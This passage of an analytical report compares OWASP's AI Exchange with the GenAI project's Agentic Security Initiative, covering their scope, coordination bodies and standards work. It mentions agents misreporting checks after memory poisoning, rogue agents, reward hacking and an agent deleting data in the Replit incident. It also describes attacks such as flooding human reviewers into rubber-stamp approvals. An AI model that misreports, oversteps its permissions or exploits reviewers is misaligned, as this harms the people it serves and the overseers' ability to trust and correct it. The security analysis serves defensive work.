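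The Exchange's overview also omits people's trust in agents, an important gap because oversight is among its main controls. Sotiropoulos describes a case in which a poisoned memory corrupts an assistant's policy checks. The assistant tells a finance officer that a supplier payment has passed them, and the officer approves a fraudulent payment. *Threats and Mitigations* adds the threat Overwhelming Human in the Loop, in which an attacker floods reviewers with requests until they approve them without looking. The approval step in the email example would be weak protection if the employee had to approve fifty messages a day. To prevent this, OWASP recommends automating low-risk approvals, ranking the rest by risk and spreading the work among reviewers.

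The projects' scopes differ most clearly on rogue agents. *OWASP ASI10*, a guide to the rogue agents entry by the security vendor PointGuard AI, explains that the entry covers how an agent behaves after it departs from its purpose. The initial cause may belong under another entry, such as ASI01 or ASI04. The ASI is less clear about whether an attacker must be involved. The threat table in *Threats and Mitigations* describes misaligned behaviour as arising "without direct malicious input", but the fuller description later in the document begins with attackers who exploit prompt injection or a model's tendency to get around constraints.

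The Exchange's overview mentions goal drift and reward hacking, in which a system scores well on a measure without doing what people wanted. However, its risk analysis focuses on manipulation by attackers and leaves ordinary errors, including hallucinations, to other sources. The Replit deletion would therefore not count among its threats, even though least model privilege could have prevented it.

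### What the Exchange covers more fully

The Exchange's advantage over the ASI is greatest for systems that don't use language models. A fraud detector that blocks payments automatically is mildly agentic by the Exchange's definition, and a criminal might evade it by adjusting a transaction until it looks normal. The ASI's documents offer little help against this kind of evasion.

The Exchange also gives much more space to attacks during training. Its matrix distinguishes poisoned training data, direct tampering with a model during development, and models already corrupted when a supplier delivers them. The ASI mostly refers readers elsewhere for these, although T17 includes compromised models and build environments.

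Developers increasingly adapt agents by changing what they remember instead of training the model further, which Sotiropoulos offers as a reason to worry less about training and more about memory. This shift moves some of the risk from a controlled training process to a running system, where outsiders may be able to influence what the agent stores. The Exchange partly supports this view, since it links agent memory to data poisoning where the memory works like training data. But a company that trains its own model still has to protect the training data, and the Exchange has more on how to do that.

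## How do the two projects coordinate, and with whom?

When the ASI launched in December 2024, OWASP promised to map the group's work to the AI Exchange, to guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and to MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. Two years later, no mapping to the Exchange appears to be public, nor does any joint document or written agreement between the two projects. They do refer readers to each other, share a few contributors and belong to the same coordination group, MOSAIC.

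### Cross-references without a map

*Threats and Mitigations* lists the Exchange alongside five other sources on general threats, including MITRE ATLAS and a NIST taxonomy. It cites the Exchange as a whole, so developers have to find the section on a particular threat themselves. The Exchange's front page lists the GenAI Security Project alongside ISO/IEC and NIST under "Ongoing collaboration and alignment with".

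The Exchange has closer ties to the GenAI project's older list, the LLM Top 10, than to the ASI. The Exchange's charter includes that list among the initiatives the Exchange should "align and feed into", and OWASP credits two contributors with adding or updating links to the list. It credits nobody with similar work for the ASI's documents.

The GenAI project has put more work into mapping its lists to outside frameworks. In January 2026, Sotiropoulos planned to map the Agentic Top 10 to frameworks including NIST's cybersecurity framework, MITRE ATLAS and a UK code of practice, but he did not name the Exchange. Emmanuel Guilherme Junior, who leads the project's data security work, built a tool that matches each risk to specific controls. A company selects the frameworks it already follows, and the tool shows which risks they leave uncovered.

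Guilherme Junior's *GenAI Security Crosswalk* describes version 2.0.0, which covers 41 risks and 20 frameworks. The 20 include three other OWASP works but not the Exchange. The OWASP GenAI Security Project's *GenAI Security Industry Framework Crosswalk* (2026) extends this to 51 risks and 25 frameworks. The project's announcement names only a few of the 25, so the Exchange could be one of the additions. It may have been absent earlier because the tool focuses on compliance and auditors don't certify companies against the Exchange. However, they don't certify against MITRE ATLAS either, and Guilherme Junior included it from the list's early versions onwards.

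### What OpenCRE can link

The Exchange uses OpenCRE, an OWASP catalogue that van der Veer helped found, to connect its text to other guidance. Each entry in OpenCRE is a requirement that several standards share. Editors attach the relevant section of each standard to that entry, which links the sections to one another. Linking eight sets of guidance to a shared catalogue takes eight mappings, while mapping every pair would take 28. The Exchange inserts the references into its own sections, and readers can also query the catalogue through a chatbot.

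OWASP says that OpenCRE links "all AI security controls and threats across standards and guidelines", but elsewhere on the same page says that it links only "many" of the standards and guidelines. Neither description mentions the ASI's threats or the Agentic Top 10, so it is unclear whether OpenCRE includes them.

Adding them would take some judgement, because the ASI's entries mostly describe failures and the Exchange sorts threats by cause. An editor would probably have to link Agent Goal Hijack to several requirements, such as limiting permissions and separating instructions from untrusted text. A reader could then find related advice quickly but would still have to check whether the two projects recommend the same thing.

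### Shared contributors and a seat at CoSAI

Besides Sonu Kumar and John Sotiropoulos, Rock Lambros has worked on both projects. Sotiropoulos listed him in the ASI's core team in January 2026, and the Exchange credits Lambros with substantial contributions, including to its framework for accepting risks. People who work on both projects can tell each group what the other is planning. However, none of the three is on the Exchange's leadership team, and the role the Exchange credits to Sotiropoulos is a past one.

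The projects' leaders have also dealt with an outside body together. In March 2025, the month both projects became flagships, the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry group, invited OWASP to join its technical steering committee. In the email thread *CosAI welcomes OWASP!*, Van der Veer (2025) told the foundation's board that OWASP would be the first non-sponsoring member to hold a seat on the committee. He suggested that he, Aruneesh Salhotra of the Exchange and Scott Clinton of the GenAI project join the call about who should represent OWASP. The thread ends before anyone chooses the representatives, but CoSAI has since publicly welcomed OWASP.

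### MOSAIC

On 21 April 2026, the Exchange's leaders and the SANS Institute, which trains security professionals, hosted an invitation-only meeting in Arlington, near Washington, for several of the main bodies that write AI security guidance. The participants formed MOSAIC, short for Multi-Organization Secure AI Coordination, that afternoon. The SANS Institute's *Global AI Security Standard Organizations Gather Under MOSAIC to Reduce Fragmentation* (2026) lists the other founders as NIST, the Cloud Security Alliance (CSA), the Center for Internet Security (CIS), CoSAI and the Berryville Institute of Machine Learning (BIML).

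SANS counted OWASP as one founder of MOSAIC, but the Center for Internet Security's *MOSAIC Coalition Launches to Operationalize AI Security Standards and Reduce Industry Fragmentation* (2026) and MOSAIC's *Collective coordination on AI security standardization* both name the Exchange and the GenAI project as separate charter members. The GenAI project is therefore a member in its own right, but there is little public evidence of how active it is, and its long press release of September 2026 does not mention MOSAIC. Van der Veer led the founding meeting and credited the idea to Shoshana Cox of the Exchange. Violeta Klein, another Exchange contributor, is credited with leadership on MOSAIC.

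The founders agreed to remain independent and to coordinate without adding committees. They planned to:

- share their scope, plans and deliverables in a standard format on GitHub
- agree on definitions of basic terms, including safety, security and risk
- write operating principles, including rules for membership.

MOSAIC's *News & announcements* also lists plans to build on OpenCRE and align with SC 42, the ISO/IEC committee on AI. The founders' public statements differ on how much MOSAIC should produce. Van der Veer said its job was "not to build another framework", while CIS announced that MOSAIC would publish best practices and start working groups immediately.

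On 7 May, van der Veer wrote to OWASP's board about what MOSAIC could achieve (van der Veer, 2026, *MOSAIC is coming to OWASP*). In the worst case, he wrote, it would map a few initiatives and list issues to align on, such as terminology. He called even that "Great!" In the best case, it would connect many organisations, help them find experts and let them speak with "one voice". He also asked the board to speed up approval of an OWASP repository because he did not want another founder to start one first. Steve Springett replied that OWASP's staff were already handling the setup and offered the board's help with publicity and introductions.

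By June 2026, MOSAIC had an OWASP repository and a website. The website's news page contained only announcements of the group's formation, and OWASP's *MOSAIC* repository had no published releases on 9 June. That was only seven weeks after the meeting, and a group that mainly exchanges plans may not need formal releases. Still, MOSAIC does not appear to have published agreed definitions or a finished map since then.

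### The GenAI project's links with governments and standards bodies

The Exchange contributes to formal standards mainly through OWASP's liaison with CEN-CENELEC. The GenAI project relies more on its members' outside roles, especially those of Sotiropoulos. In his January slides, he describes himself as OWASP's lead in a consortium run by NIST's AI Safety Institute. He also wrote the implementation guide for the UK government's code of practice on AI cybersecurity, published in January 2025.

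That code became the basis of EN 304 223, a standard from the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI). ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI)* (2026) gives the standard's adoption date as 8 December 2025. Its 13 principles cover an AI system from design to disposal, and include assessing threats, securing the supply chain, testing the system and monitoring its behaviour. ETSI refers readers to a technical report, TR 104 128, for examples of how to apply them. This report is probably the successor to Sotiropoulos's guide.

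The ETSI standard has close ties to an ASI leader, but its background references include the AI Exchange and none of the GenAI project's publications. Companies don't have to follow these references to comply, so the citation is a sign that ETSI recognizes the Exchange rather than evidence that it copied the Exchange's text. None of the standard's 13 principles is specifically about agents, although an addendum on agents is in progress, according to Sotiropoulos's slides.

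The same slides describe EN 304 223 as "harmonised" with the EU AI Act and as a CEN/CENELEC standard. An ETSI committee wrote it, and it is not one of the standards the European Commission requested from CEN and CENELEC for the Act. It may well be compatible with the Act, but following it does not give a company a presumption of conformity.

The ASI also has an expert review board. When it released the Agentic Top 10, the OWASP GenAI Security Project (2025) said the board included representatives of NIST, the European Commission and the Alan Turing Institute, a British research institute. Sotiropoulos's slides from a month later list eleven members, including one from NIST and two from the Turing Institute. They include no one from the Commission, though one member is listed as an adviser to the EU. The board gives the ASI expert criticism, but a review by a NIST employee is not an endorsement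 by NIST.

In June 2026, the ASI added an Agentic Research Council to bring academics, companies and governments together. The council plans to keep a public list of research topics, sponsor PhD work and feed the results into guidance and standards, as Poireault (2026) reported in *Infosecurity Europe*. Sotiropoulos told him that researchers and practitioners already informed each other "in an ad hoc fashion", and that the council would make this more coordinated. The council's first topic is the security of multi-agent systems, where testing each agent separately may miss dangers that arise only when agents interact.

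The *Agent Control Standard (ACS)*, donated to the OWASP GenAI Security Project, specifies how an agent platform should provide "hooks", points at which other software can inspect or stop a step before the agent continues. It also describes policies that developers can move between agent frameworks. A company might, for example, write one rule against emailing unknown addresses and apply it to agents from several suppliers. This would fit the Exchange's advice to enforce limits outside the model. Despite its name, the ACS does not have the formal status of an ISO or European standard.

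### Does overlapping guidance confuse practitioners?

MOSAIC's founders think conflicting AI security guidance is a problem. Rob T. Lee, SANS's head of research, said students who ask which AI security framework to follow get different answers from respected sources. SANS gave the example of ten documents with ten definitions of "AI risk". In its description of MOSAIC's purpose, OWASP warns that teams combine incompatible approaches or give up on guidance.

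The complaint is plausible, but the statistics in the SANS announcement don't establish it. According to a SANS survey, 60 percent of organisations say their teams lack the skills to defend against current threats, and 27 percent report breaches linked to such gaps. But a company could lack skilled staff even if every framework used the same terms. Neither SANS nor CIS cites a breach that resulted from conflicting guidance.

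The two OWASP projects can also reply that they serve different needs. The OWASP GenAI Security Project reported over 10,000 downloads of its 2026 LLM Top 10 within 48 hours, so short lists are clearly in demand. Its front page, *Identifying and tackling the risks of Gen AI systems and applications*, also offers quarterly roundups of attacks and incidents, which are useful as dated records. Jason Rebholz, head of the security company Evoke, recalled that OWASP's research was one of the few resources available when he began working on agent security. His account suggests that the early work on agents filled a gap, though he is not neutral, because his company sponsors the GenAI project.

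That reply justifies having two formats, but not leaving readers to work out how they fit together. An engineer who uses both has to discover that Agent Goal Hijack in one corresponds mainly to prompt injection in the other. A short table of these matches, maintained by both projects, would remove much of that work without merging the projects or changing either classification.

The need for coordination is likely to grow. The Exchange's planned material on multi-agent systems, due before summer 2026, covers the subject that the ASI's research council chose first. Contributors have already added a staged process for agent actions that cannot be undone, and a control for isolating the services that a sandboxed agent may use. The Exchange's roadmap also includes a separate workstream, led by van der Veer and Yuvaraj Govindarjulu, to map the Exchange to leading frameworks. The roadmap names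 NIST, MITRE ATLAS and ETSI, but not the ASI.
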